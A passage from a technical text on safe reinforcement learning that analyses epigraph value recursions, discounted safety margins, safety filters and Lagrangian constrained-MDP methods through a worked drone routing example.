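Since $\kappa(J - z) = \gamma\,\kappa(J' - z')$, the earlier derivation still holds when $J - z$ is multiplied by $\kappa$. So $V_\kappa$ satisfies the same recursion as $\hat V$, which is the case $\kappa = 1$.

The ambiguity is harmless for $\kappa > 0$, because changing $\kappa$ only rescales one part of the score relative to the other and leaves $z^*$ unchanged.

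At $\kappa = 0$ the return drops out, and what remains is the safety value $V_s(x)$, here with discounted margins. Substituting it confirms this. The safety value obeys

$$V_s(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \gamma \max_a V_s(x')\big\},$$

which is the recursion for $\hat V$ with the thresholds crossed out, as Tayal and colleagues observe. A function that equals $V_s(x)$ at every $z$ is therefore an exact solution. It passes every threshold at every state from which the agent can stay safe, and so makes $z^*$ infinite there.

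Something outside the recursion has to exclude this solution. Applying the recursion $n$ times shows what:

$$V(x,z) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}} \min\Big\{\min_{s<n} \gamma^s \ell(x_s),\;\; \gamma^n V(x_n, z_n)\Big\}, \qquad z_n = \frac{z - \sum_{s<n} \gamma^s r(x_s)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The rewards now enter only through $z_n$. If the collected rewards fall short of $z$, then $z_n$ grows like $1/\gamma^n$, while the factor in front of $V$ shrinks like $\gamma^n$. If $V$ falls in proportion to $z$, with slope $-\kappa$, the two effects cancel and the last term tends to $\kappa(J - z)$. If $V$ is bounded, the shrinking factor drives the last term to zero, so the rewards have no effect and only $V_s$ is left.

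Tayal and colleagues say they discount the margins to make the recursion a contraction. This means that applying its right-hand side to any two functions multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor below 1, here $\gamma$. A contraction on bounded functions has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated application converges to it from any bounded starting guess. The recursion is a contraction on bounded functions, but its bounded solution is $V_s$. The function they want, $\hat V$, falls without limit as $z$ increases, so this argument does not show that the recursion converges to it.

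An algorithm that starts from zero everywhere and applies the recursion repeatedly will therefore converge to $V_s$ rather than $\hat V$. If it starts from $-z$ instead, then after $n$ rounds it has the exact epigraph value of a task that stops after $n$ steps, and this value converges to $\hat V$ as $n$ grows.

Clipping the next threshold $z'$ to the search range can break the recursion. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a search range of 0 to 100, a state with reward 0 turns a threshold of 100 into about 101, which a programmer might reasonably clip back to 100. But every sensible function on a bounded range is bounded, so unless the task has an end condition that fixes the values, $V_s$ becomes the only solution and $\hat V$ no longer satisfies the recursion. Tayal and colleagues found that networks trained on limited data drift towards $V_s$. They counter this with a penalty based on the decomposition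 bound, $\hat V(x,z) \le \min\{V_r(x) - z,\, V_s(x)\}$, whose first term forces the value to fall as $z$ rises.

Safety recursions have a similar problem even without thresholds. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study an undiscounted version that labels each state and action 0 if the agent can still avoid failure and 1 if it can't. Labelling everything 1 satisfies their equation, because an action is labelled 1 if it leads to a state where failure is unavoidable. They prove that every other solution identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever but which it can't enter from outside. Their algorithm avoids the all-1 solution by adding some states known to be safe to the training data, which serve the same purpose as the end condition in the drone example.

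### Two ways to discount a safety margin

In tasks that never end, discounting the margins as $\gamma^s \ell(x_s)$ hides how far a safe agent keeps from danger. On a trajectory that is safe forever, every discounted margin is at least 0, and if the margins are bounded, the discounted margins shrink towards 0, so their infimum is exactly 0. No policy can then score above 0, so $\hat V$ is 0 at thresholds that pass and negative at those that fail.

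The test $\hat V(x,z) \ge 0$ still gives the right answer, but the strict test $\hat V(x,z) > 0$ rejects every threshold at every state. Tayal and colleagues use the non-strict test in their main text and proof, but the strict test in their formal statement of the result and the pseudocode for training the policy. With exact values, the strict test would set $z^*$ to the bottom of the search range everywhere, and the agent would behave as if no state were safe. Their agents performed well, so the trained networks presumably don't reproduce the exact infinite-horizon values. But if the true value is 0 across all passing thresholds, the result of either test depends on the sign of a small error.

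Finite episodes help only a little, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the margin of 25 that Tayal and colleagues use for safe states, the discounted margin after 1,000 steps is about 0.001.

But allowing some tolerance lets the test accept a policy that is certain to fail, if the failure comes late enough. For example, if the test accepts any value above −0.01, failures have margin −1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 459 or later is discounted to less than 0.01 in magnitude, so the policy passes.

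The preference for wide margins also disappears. If the three-route task went on forever with discounted margins, waiting and the detour would both score 0 at a threshold of 0, so the recursion would rank them equally.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar trade-off with a different method. They sum a discounted running cost that is negative inside a target set and zero outside it. They prove that, at any discount rate, the lowest total is negative exactly when the system can reach the target. They note that avoidance works the same way, with the minimum over controls replaced by a maximum. The total is then 0 for every state from which the agent can stay out of the failure set, so the boundary is exact, but again all safe states have the same value.

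A second kind of discounting keeps the margin positive. It comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, and applies to the safety value alone:

$$V(x) = (1 - \gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \max_a V(x')\big\}.$$

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, explain such formulas by supposing that the episode may end at any step. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends at the current step, and only the current margin counts. Otherwise it continues, and the worse of the current margin and the future value counts. If the margin is always $m$, then $V = m$ solves the equation, since $(1-\gamma)m + \gamma m = m$. The right-hand side of the equation is a contraction in $V$, so this is the only bounded solution.

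The cost is that the boundary between safe and doomed states can move. Take margins of 25 and −1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a state from which the agent is certain to fail in four steps and then stay failed. The failed state has value −1. Working backwards, each earlier state has value $0.25 + 0.99V'$, where $V'$ is the value of the state after it:

$$-1 \;\to\; -0.74 \;\to\; -0.483 \;\to\; -0.228 \;\to\; +0.025.$$

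Four steps before an inevitable failure, the value is positive and the state counts as safe. This warning about combining the margins with this kind of discounting does not apply to the results of Tayal and colleagues, who use the same margins with the first kind. The table compares the methods for the same margins and discount.

| From this state, the agent | No discount | $\gamma^s \ell(x_s)$ | Fisac and colleagues |
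|---|---|---|---|
| never fails | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| fails in 1 step | −1 | −0.99 | −0.74 |
| fails in 4 steps | −1 | −0.96 | 0.02 |
| fails in 50 steps | −1 | −0.61 | 9.27 |
| fails in 500 steps | −1 | −0.007 | 24.83 |

The first kind of discounting always gives the right sign, but it makes distant failures hard to distinguish from safety. The second leaves a wide gap between safe states and imminent failures, but gives the wrong sign for everything in between.

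How far from failure the error begins depends on the margins and on $\gamma$. If safe states have margin $m$ and failure states have margin $-c$, a state $n$ steps from failure has value $m - (m + c)\gamma^n$, which is positive once $\gamma^n < m/(m+c)$. With margins of 1 and −1 instead of 25 and −1, the value is wrongly positive for states at least 69 steps from failure, instead of at least 4. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 with the original margins changes this distance to 40 steps.

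A margin that shrinks as danger approaches also helps. If the four states before the failure have margins 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first of them has value −0.86, which is clearly negative. The example is so bad because its margin drops abruptly from 25 to −1.

Mixing in $\ell(x)$ can only raise the value, because $\ell(x)$ is at least as large as $\min\{\ell(x), \max_a V(x')\}$. Every safe state is therefore still classified as safe, but so are some states from which failure is unavoidable. For safety, this is the worse direction to err in, and Hsu and colleagues remark that the method does not guarantee a conservative safe set. Their own recursion, for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding failure, errs on the cautious side, and its set of acceptable states approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

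Other discounted formulations involve the same compromise. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, also obtains a contraction with a unique solution, but according to Solanki and colleagues, that solution matches the true reachable set only as the discounting vanishes. Castellano and colleagues say that users of discounted safety values must set conservative cut-offs to compensate, which restricts exploration further.

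Nor can Fisac and colleagues' formula simply replace the epigraph recursion. Suppose someone writes $\hat V(x',z')$ in place of $V(x')$ and keeps the threshold update. At the drone's end state, with reward 0 and margin 3 forever, the solution that falls with slope −1 at high thresholds is then $\min\{3,\, 3 - z\}$. For $z \ge 0$ the check is

$$(1-\gamma)\,3 + \gamma\,(3 - z/\gamma) = 3 - z.$$

This is zero at $z = 3$, so a return of 3 looks attainable when there is no reward left, because the margin is counted as return. The constant 3 also solves the equation, so the equation still has a solution that ignores $z$.

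Tasks that end after a known number of steps avoid the dilemma. With $\gamma = 1$ and the end condition $\min\{\ell, -z\}$, the recursion has a single solution, the boundary is exact, and safe states keep their full margins. A designer can then require a minimum margin. Zhang and colleagues, whose recursion is undiscounted, set the margin to at least 0.5 in safe states and at most −0.5 in failures, and accept a threshold only if the predicted worst margin is at least some buffer $\xi$. In a simulated task where three agents must form a line, raising $\xi$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4% to 100%, but also raised the average cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

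## Reward value, safety value and the gap between them

The epigraph value $\hat V(x,z)$ takes a lot of computation because it depends on a threshold as well as a state. The reward value $V_r(x)$ and the safety value $V_s(x)$ depend on the state alone, and a learning algorithm can estimate each without the other. Together they give an upper bound on $\hat V$, but they do not determine the highest safe return.

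### Three maxima over policies

Let $J(\pi)$ and $S(\pi)$ again be the return and the worst margin of policy $\pi$ from state $x$. Then

$$V_r(x) = \max_\pi J(\pi), \qquad V_s(x) = \max_\pi S(\pi), \qquad z^*(x) = \max_{\pi:\, S(\pi) \ge 0} J(\pi).$$

Both $V_r$ and $z^*$ are returns, and $z^*$ can't exceed $V_r$ because it is a maximum over fewer policies. $V_s$ is a margin, measured in metres for the drone, and its sign shows whether any safe policy exists. At the depot, each maximum comes from a different route.

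| Quantity | Policies compared | Value at the depot | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_r$ | all, by return | 10 | direct |
| $V_s$ | all, by worst margin | 2 | waiting |
| $z^*$ | safe ones only, by return | 6 | detour |

The safety value also differs from the current margin $\ell(x)$ because it accounts for what can still go wrong. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes it for a simulated car on a race track. The faster the car, the further the set $\{V_s \ge 0\}$ shrinks from the edges of the track. The car can brake by at most 1 m/s², so at 1.4 m/s it needs almost a metre to slow to its lowest permitted speed, 0.1 m/s. If it is heading straight for an edge half a metre away, its margin is still positive but its safety value is negative.

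In tasks that never end, discounting the margins makes $V_s$ exactly 0 wherever the agent can stay safe. Akametalu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the largest possible margin before discounting and adding it back afterwards. Safe states then keep their margins, but a failure far enough in the future gets a positive value, as it does with Fisac and colleagues' formula.

Tayal and colleagues use "envelope" in more than one sense. They call $z^*$ the performance envelope and the set $\{x : V_s(x) \ge 0\}$ the safety envelope, but later in the paper they call the functions $V_r$ and $V_s$ the reward and safety envelopes. At the depot, the "reward envelope" is therefore 10 and the "performance envelope" is 6. "Safety envelope" can mean the set or the function, and below it means the set.

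### The decomposition bound

Take any policy $\pi$ and any threshold $z$. The score $\min\{J(\pi) - z,\, S(\pi)\}$ is at most $J(\pi) - z$, which is at most $V_r(x) - z$. It is also at most $S(\pi)$, which is at most $V_s(x)$. Since this is true of every policy, it is true of the best one:

$$\hat V(x,z) \le \min\{V_r(x) - z,\; V_s(x)\}.$$

This is a case of the sup-min inequality, by which the largest minimum is never greater than the minimum of the largest values. The left side uses the return and margin of a single policy, while the right side can combine the return of one policy with the margin of another.

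For one fixed policy there is nothing to maximise, and the two sides are equal. If $\hat V^\pi$ is the policy's own epigraph value, then by definition

$$\hat V^\pi(x,z) = \min\{J(\pi) - z,\; S(\pi)\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues rely on this, with the signs reversed for costs. They train one network to predict the current policy's total cost and another to predict its worst constraint violation, and combine the two predictions. Learning the two values separately therefore works as long as both describe the same policy. The equality requires deterministic moves, because with random ones the return and the worst margin vary from run to run, and the average of a minimum can be lower than the minimum of the averages.

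With a choice of policies, a gap can open. At the depot the bound is $\min\{10 - z,\, 2\}$.

| Threshold $z$ | Bound | $\hat V$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 12 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Tayal and colleagues write that the inequality is strict whenever the policy with the highest return differs from the policy with the widest margin, but the table shows that it is strict only for some thresholds. If $z$ is low enough, the return from waiting exceeds $z$ by more than waiting's margin of 2, so waiting attains the bound alone. If $z$ is high enough, the direct route attains the bound because its return falls short of $z$ by more than the size of its safety violation.

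The exact range follows from the same reasoning. Let $\pi_r$ be a policy with the highest return and $\pi_s$ one with the widest margin (if several tie, take the best of them on the other measure). The inequality is strict exactly when

$$J(\pi_s) - V_s(x) \;<\; z \;<\; V_r(x) - S(\pi_r).$$

For the drone, this is between $1 - 2 = -1$ and $10 + 1 = 11$. The width of the range, 12, is the return lost by waiting (9) plus the margin lost by taking the direct route (3). If one policy is best on both return and margin, the width is zero and the bound is exact at every threshold.

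Tayal and colleagues also say that $\hat V$ should be roughly $V_r - z$ where $V_s$ is large. This holds only if the policy with the highest return is itself safe enough. At the depot with $z = 6$, for example, $V_r - z$ is 4 but $\hat V$ is 0.

### Why the bound gives 10 instead of 6

Suppose a designer uses the bound in place of $\hat V$ to find the largest threshold that passes. At the depot, the bound $\min\{10 - z,\, 2\}$ crosses zero at $z = 10$, while $\hat V$ crosses it at $z = 6$. In general, the bound gives a threshold of $V_r(x)$ wherever a safe policy exists, even if the best safe policy has a much lower return. This threshold is correct only if some policy with the highest return is also safe.

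The error affects the drone's behaviour as well as its forecast. At a threshold of 10, the direct route scores −1, the detour −4 and waiting −9, so the drone takes the direct route past the power line.

No function of $V_r$ and $V_s$ can give the highest safe return, $z^*$, in every case. If the detour closed, $z^*$ would drop from 6 to 1. If the detour's return rose to 9 instead, $z^*$ would be 9. In both cases, $V_r$ would still be 10 and $V_s$ would still be 2.

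Comparing actions rather than states doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the direct and waiting options now share a first leg, which takes the drone to a junction with reward 0 and margin 3, where it must choose between them. The detour still leaves the depot separately.

| First move from the depot | Highest return afterwards | Widest margin afterwards | Highest safe return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
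| To the junction | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Onto the detour | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |

The junction's return of 10 and safety margin of 2 come from different continuations, and the drone can follow only one. The best it can safely do from the junction is wait, for a return of 1. But because both values are higher at the junction, any rule that prefers more of each will send the drone there.

The epigraph value avoids this mistake because it scores each continuation as a whole. At a threshold of 6, the junction has a value of −1 and the detour has a value of 0, so the drone takes the detour.

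### Safety filters

Many systems nevertheless combine a reward policy with a separate safety value, in an arrangement called a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe its three parts. A monitor checks each action that the reward policy proposes, a fallback policy can keep the system safe, and an intervention rule determines what happens when a proposal fails the check. The simplest rule is a switch:

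$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{reward}}(x) & \text{if } V_s(x') \ge 0, \text{ where } x' \text{ is the state this action leads to},\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ chooses the action with the highest safety value.

If $V_s$ is exact and the agent starts inside the safety envelope, it never leaves. A proposal that passes keeps the agent inside by definition, and if the proposal fails, the fallback has a safe action available because $V_s(x) \ge 0$. A designer can also compute the safety value once and reuse it for any task with the same dynamics and failure set.

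The filter can reduce return. In the original three-route example, the reward policy proposes the direct route, the monitor rejects it, and the fallback picks the safest alternative, which is waiting. The drone earns 1 when it could have earned 6. A less restrictive filter might choose the most rewarding action that passes the check, which here would be the detour. But that filter also fails when the junction is added. Flying to the junction is safe, so the monitor doesn't intervene until the drone is there and can no longer take the detour.

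A second problem is chattering. A reward policy that ignores the filter may repeatedly steer the system towards the edge of the safe set, and the fallback pushes it back each time. A drone whose reward policy would take it across the power line could hover in front of the line indefinitely instead of taking another route. Zhang and colleagues note that shielded policies can end in deadlock when there are several robots.

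Filters based on control barrier functions make the correction smoother. They consider only actions that keep a function $h$ of the state from falling too fast, for example by more than a tenth of its value per step, and pick the one closest to the proposed action. This slows the agent before it reaches the edge. Wang and colleagues point out that such functions often describe a smaller safe set than $V_s$ does. A smoother correction also doesn't help the agent at the depot choose which way to go.

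Tayal and colleagues say that filters built from separately learned values often sacrifice performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this loss comes from how the designer trains the reward policy. They put the filter inside the training environment, so that every action the learner tries passes through it first. They prove that an optimal policy for this filtered environment, run with the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy if the filter intervenes only when an action could lead out of the largest possible safe set.

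In the junction example, when the drone tries the direct route during training, the filter makes it wait instead, and the drone collects 1. It learns that the junction is worth 1 and the detour 6, so it takes the detour. It learns $z^*$ rather than $V_r$ because the filter limits the maximum in Bellman's recursion to actions that leave the drone able to stay safe.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024) takes a similar approach in continuous time. It uses the safety value to turn the constraint on states into limits on actions, and proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to the original.

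Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal and circling inside a square wall. One filter used a neural estimate of $V_s$ and allowed some violations because of approximation errors. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car then reached a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. With either filter, the final return matched or beat that of two standard algorithms without one. So filtering need not reduce return, but the method needs an environment in which the learner can try actions, which an offline dataset doesn't provide.

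Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address the mismatch differently. They cap the task value with the safety value of the policy the agent is currently learning, rather than that of the safest policy. The two values then depend on each other, and a tiny change in the task value can switch the preferred action and make the safety value jump. They can therefore prove a contraction for each value only while the other is fixed, and they update the safety value on a much faster timescale to make the pair converge. Their cap also compares returns directly with margins, so they rescale the margins to match.

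### From the bound down to the epigraph value

The bound still helps compute $\hat V$ because it rules out every threshold above $V_r(x)$. Bisection at the depot can therefore use 10 as its upper end. The lower end can be the return of any known safe policy, such as waiting.

The bound is also a good starting guess for the discounted recursion. Let $TV$ be the recursion's right-hand side, $\min\{\ell(x),\, \gamma \max_a V(x', z')\}$, and let $U_0(x,z) = \min\{V_r(x) - z,\, V_s(x)\}$ and $U_{n+1} = TU_n$.

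None of these functions falls below $\hat V$. Raising $V$ never lowers $TV$, because maxima, minima and multiplication by $\gamma$ all preserve order. Since $U_0 \ge \hat V$ and $T\hat V = \hat V$, we have $U_1 \ge \hat V$, then $U_2 \ge \hat V$, and so on.

The sequence also never rises. Applying the sup-min inequality to the choice of action gives

$$U_1(x,z) \;\le\; \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \gamma \max_a V_r(x') - \gamma z',\; \gamma \max_a V_s(x')\big\}.$$

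The middle term equals $V_r(x) - z$ by Bellman's equation for $V_r$ and the threshold update. The other two terms combine to give $V_s(x)$ by the recursion for $V_s$. The right-hand side is therefore $U_0(x,z)$, so $U_1 \le U_0$. Each round preserves order, so $U_{k+1} \le U_k$ for every later $k$ as well.

It remains to show that the sequence reaches $\hat V$ and doesn't stop somewhere above it. Each round multiplies the largest gap between $U_n$ and $\hat V$ by at most $\gamma$. Both functions are unbounded in $z$, but only the *gap* has to be bounded at the start, and it is. The policy $\pi_r$ alone guarantees that $\hat V(x,z) \ge \min\{V_r(x) - z,\, S(\pi_r)\}$, which is below $U_0(x,z)$ by at most $V_s(x) - S(\pi_r)$. If $D$ is the largest value of that difference over all states, then

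$$0 \;\le\; U_n(x,z) - \hat V(x,z) \;\le\; \gamma^n D.$$

$V_r$ and $D$ are finite if rewards and margins, respectively, are bounded. Tayal and colleagues use margins of 25 and −1. If the task never ends, the discounted worst margins then lie between −1 and 0, so $D$ is at most 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is below 0.01 after 459 rounds.

The junction example, with $\gamma = 1$, shows the correction at work. The table gives the largest threshold that passes after each round.

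| Rounds | At the junction | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first round shows at the junction that the return of 10 is unsafe, and the second passes this result back to the depot. In general, $U_n$ treats the first $n$ steps exactly and the rest as if the agent could have the highest return and the widest margin together. Stopping early can therefore only overstate the highest safe return, which is more dangerous than understating it.

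Working down from an upper bound is also an established technique for computing the safety value $V_s(x)$. Akametalu and colleagues describe the undiscounted version, which starts from the upper bound $\ell(x)$. The starting point is essential in this version because the recursion has many solutions.

The estimate $\gamma^n D$ assumes that every round is exact. The algorithm has to find the best of all actions, know the true next state, leave $z'$ unclipped and store the result without error. The convergence proof in *Contract2Reach* (2026), for a related safety recursion, also holds "under exact operator evaluation". If each round adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the errors can build up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 1, as large as the gap at the start. The errors can also push the sequence below $\hat V$.

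Errors in $V_r$ and $V_s$ themselves matter less here. Bounded errors affect only the starting point, and each exact round shrinks their effect by a factor of $\gamma$. But the effect persists when the bound permanently caps $\hat V$, as in the penalty that Tayal and colleagues use in training, where an estimate of $V_r$ that is too low keeps pushing $\hat V$ down.

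## Comparison with Lagrangian and constrained-MDP methods

Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning search over a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on constraint violations, whereas the epigraph form searches over a return threshold. For a constrained MDP with a positive budget and one known set of transition probabilities, Lagrangian methods have solid theoretical support, and the epigraph form gives the same answer. The reason to prefer the epigraph form is the zero-budget case, where an expected-cost constraint becomes a state-wise one.

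### Visit frequencies and linear programming

A policy's return is not a linear function of its action probabilities. If a route takes two decisions, for example, its probability is the product of two action probabilities. Counting visits removes the products. Let $\rho(x,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, discounted in the same way as the rewards:

$$\rho(x,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(x_t = x,\, a_t = a).$$

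If reward and cost share a discount factor, both totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the constrained MDP becomes

$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \sum_{x,a} \rho(x,a)\, r(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x,a} \rho(x,a)\, c(x,a) \le B,$$

$$\sum_a \rho(x,a) = d_0(x) + \gamma \sum_{x',a'} P(x \mid x',a')\, \rho(x',a') \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Here $d_0(x)$ is the probability of starting in $x$, and $P(x \mid x',a')$ is the probability of moving to $x$ after action $a'$ in state $x'$. The last line requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals by transition. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, call this the Bellman flow constraint and recover the policy from the frequencies as $\pi(a \mid x) = \rho(x,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(x,a')$. Since the objective and constraints are linear in $\rho$,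 a standard linear-programming solver finds the optimum.

The Lagrangian gives an upper bound on that optimum. For a fixed $\lambda \ge 0$, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J(\pi) - \lambda(J_c(\pi) - B)$ over all policies. A policy within the budget has $J_c(\pi) \le B$, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and $d(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the lowest $d(\lambda)$ minus that best return.

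*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that the linear programme and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions, even with a countably infinite state space. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon et al., 2019) proved a similar result for continuous states and actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the budget.

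The proof that the duality gap is zero relies on the best return, $R(B)$, being a concave function of the budget $B$. Averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two budgets gives frequencies that still satisfy the flow constraint, so some policy has exactly those frequencies. Its return and cost are the averages of the two policies' returns and costs, so $R(B)$ is concave. A concave curve lies on or below its tangent, and the slope of the tangent at $B$ is the multiplier that makes the gap zero. Slater's condition ensures that $B$ isn't at the left-hand end of the curve, where the tangent may be vertical.

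All of this requires a single transition law. When several laws are possible, the worst law for return may differ from the worst law for cost, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a non-zero duality gap.

### A 25% allowance for failure

In the three-route example, let the cost of entering the failure set be 1 and the budget be $B = 0.25$. The visit frequency of each intermediate state is the probability of taking its route. The best policy flies direct 25% of the time and takes the detour otherwise, for a return of $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$.

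The table shows the Lagrangian of each route at several multipliers.

| $\lambda$ | Direct | Detour | Waiting | $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The lowest $d(\lambda)$ is 7, at $\lambda = 4$, so there is no duality gap. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the failure budget. For budgets up to 1, the best return is $R(B) = 6 + 4B$, so allowing one more percentage point of failure raises it by 0.04.

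A drone that always takes the same route can earn only 6, because always taking the direct route has a cost of 1. An optimal policy needs only a little randomness, however. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. The drone has one constraint and needs one extra action, at the depot.

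The two routes tie at $\lambda = 4$, so maximising the Lagrangian doesn't determine how often the drone should fly direct. An algorithm that maximises it could fly direct every time. Suppose the algorithm adds $J_c - B$ to $\lambda$ after every round, and flies direct when there is a tie. Once $\lambda$ reaches 4, a direct flight raises it to 4.75, and three detours bring it back to 4. This cycle repeats forever. Its average is the optimal mixture, but no single round uses the optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines the limits of learning from weighted rewards and rules out non-convexity as their cause because the duality gap is zero.

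A policy can also meet an average budget overall while exceeding it from some starting states. Suppose flights start equally often from two depots, and the direct route beats the detour by 4 at the first and by 1 at the second. With a 25% allowance, it is best to fly direct on half the flights from the first depot and none from the second. The failure rate at the first depot is then 50%, so the policy seems to break its limit if that depot is considered alone. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle, by which the remainder of an optimal policy is optimal for the remaining problem. Constraints on each individual path don't have this drawback.

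### The same problem in epigraph form

A static epigraph form, which compares whole policies and uses no recursion, handles the 25% allowance as well. It replaces the worst margin with the unused part of the budget:

$$W(z) = \max_\pi \min\{J(\pi) - z,\; B - J_c(\pi)\}.$$

A drone that flies direct with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the detour has return $6 + 4p$ and cost $p$, so its score is $\min\{6 + 4p - z,\; 0.25 - p\}$. The first number rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the best $p$ makes them equal. This gives $p = (z - 5.75)/5$ and

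$$W(z) = \frac{7 - z}{5} \qquad \text{for } 5.75 \le z \le 10.75.$$

The largest threshold that passes is 7, with $p = 0.25$. If the drone must commit to one route, the largest is 6. Both answers match those of the constrained MDP.

The minimum in the epigraph form implicitly contains the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, because the smaller of two numbers is their lowest weighted average, with weights $w$ and $1 - w$ between 0 and 1. At $z = 7$, the weights are $w = 1/5$ on return and $4/5$ on cost. The weighted average is then $\tfrac15 \times 3 - \tfrac45 \times 0.75 = 0$ for the direct route and $-\tfrac15 \times 1 + \tfrac45 \times 0.25 = 0$ for the detour. The cost weight is 4 times the return weight, which matches $\lambda = 4$, and in general $w = 1/(1 + \lambda)$. With an average budget and randomised policies, the two methods reach the same solution but compute different things along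 the way.

### How a zero budget drives the multiplier up

To forbid failure altogether, a constrained MDP sets $B = 0$ and charges for any negative margin. The cost of a policy is then

$$C(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \max\{0,\, -\ell(x_t)\},$$

and the Lagrangian is $J(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$. So and Fan argue that this makes training unstable. The usual update is $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, C(\pi)$, with step size $\eta$. Since $C$ is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls. The policy follows the gradient $\nabla J - \lambda \nabla C$, whose second term grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so the longer the policy goes on failing, the larger its updates become. From some starting states the agent may have no way to stay safe. $C$ then never reaches zero, and $\lambda$ grows without limit.

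A return threshold doesn't have this effect because it is added, not multiplied. The gradient of $J - z$ is $\nabla J$ for any $z$, so the gradient of the epigraph score is either $\nabla J$ or the gradient of the worst margin. The threshold also stays within the range of possible returns. Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument for teams of robots.

A multiplier that never falls isn't harmful in itself. In the three-route example with $\eta = 1$, the drone flies direct while $\lambda$ climbs from 0 to 5, then takes the detour. From then on $C$ is zero, so $\lambda$ stays at 5. The zero budget is easier to handle here than the 25% allowance, under which the drone alternated between routes forever.

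The trouble starts when some violations persist. Suppose the drone explores by occasionally varying its actions, and that this takes it into the failure set on 1% of detour flights but never while it waits. Each update then adds $0.01\eta$ to $\lambda$. The detour is worth $6 - 0.01\lambda$ and waiting is worth 1, so once $\lambda$ passes 500 the drone prefers to wait. Its violations stop, $\lambda$ stops too, and the drone goes on earning 1 even if the exploration ends. This fits So and Fan's observation that many Lagrangian methods concentrate on the constraint at the expense of the task. The epigraph score is much less sensitive to the same noise. Averaged over flights, it lowers the largest passing threshold only from 6 to about 5.99, at which the drone still takes the detour. (An average score of zero no longer certifies that every flight is safe, however.)

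States with no safe policy cause a subtler problem. Suppose half of all flights start so close to the line, and so fast, that the drone is bound to come within 4 metres of it. Then $C$ is at least 0.5, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the multiplier reaches 500 within 10,000 updates. If $\nabla C$ were computed exactly, this might do no harm, because $\nabla C$ is zero once the drone has made those violations as mild as it can. But a learning algorithm estimates $\nabla C$ from a sample of flights, and $\lambda$ multiplies the estimation error. According to So and Fan, $\lambda$ grows until training becomes unstable or $\lambda$ reaches a preset cap.

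In the epigraph form, the units of the margin affect the size of its gradient, but the designer chooses them once and they stay fixed during training.

### Slater's condition without any slack

No policy has a cost below zero, so Slater's condition always fails at a budget of zero. What this takes away is a limit on the multiplier. Suppose some policy has return $J_0$ and a cost that is $\varphi$ below the budget. Its Lagrangian is $J_0 + \lambda\varphi$, which can't exceed $d(\lambda)$. At the best multiplier $\lambda^*$, $d(\lambda^*)$ equals the best return $R(B)$, so

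$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R(B) - J_0}{\varphi}.$$

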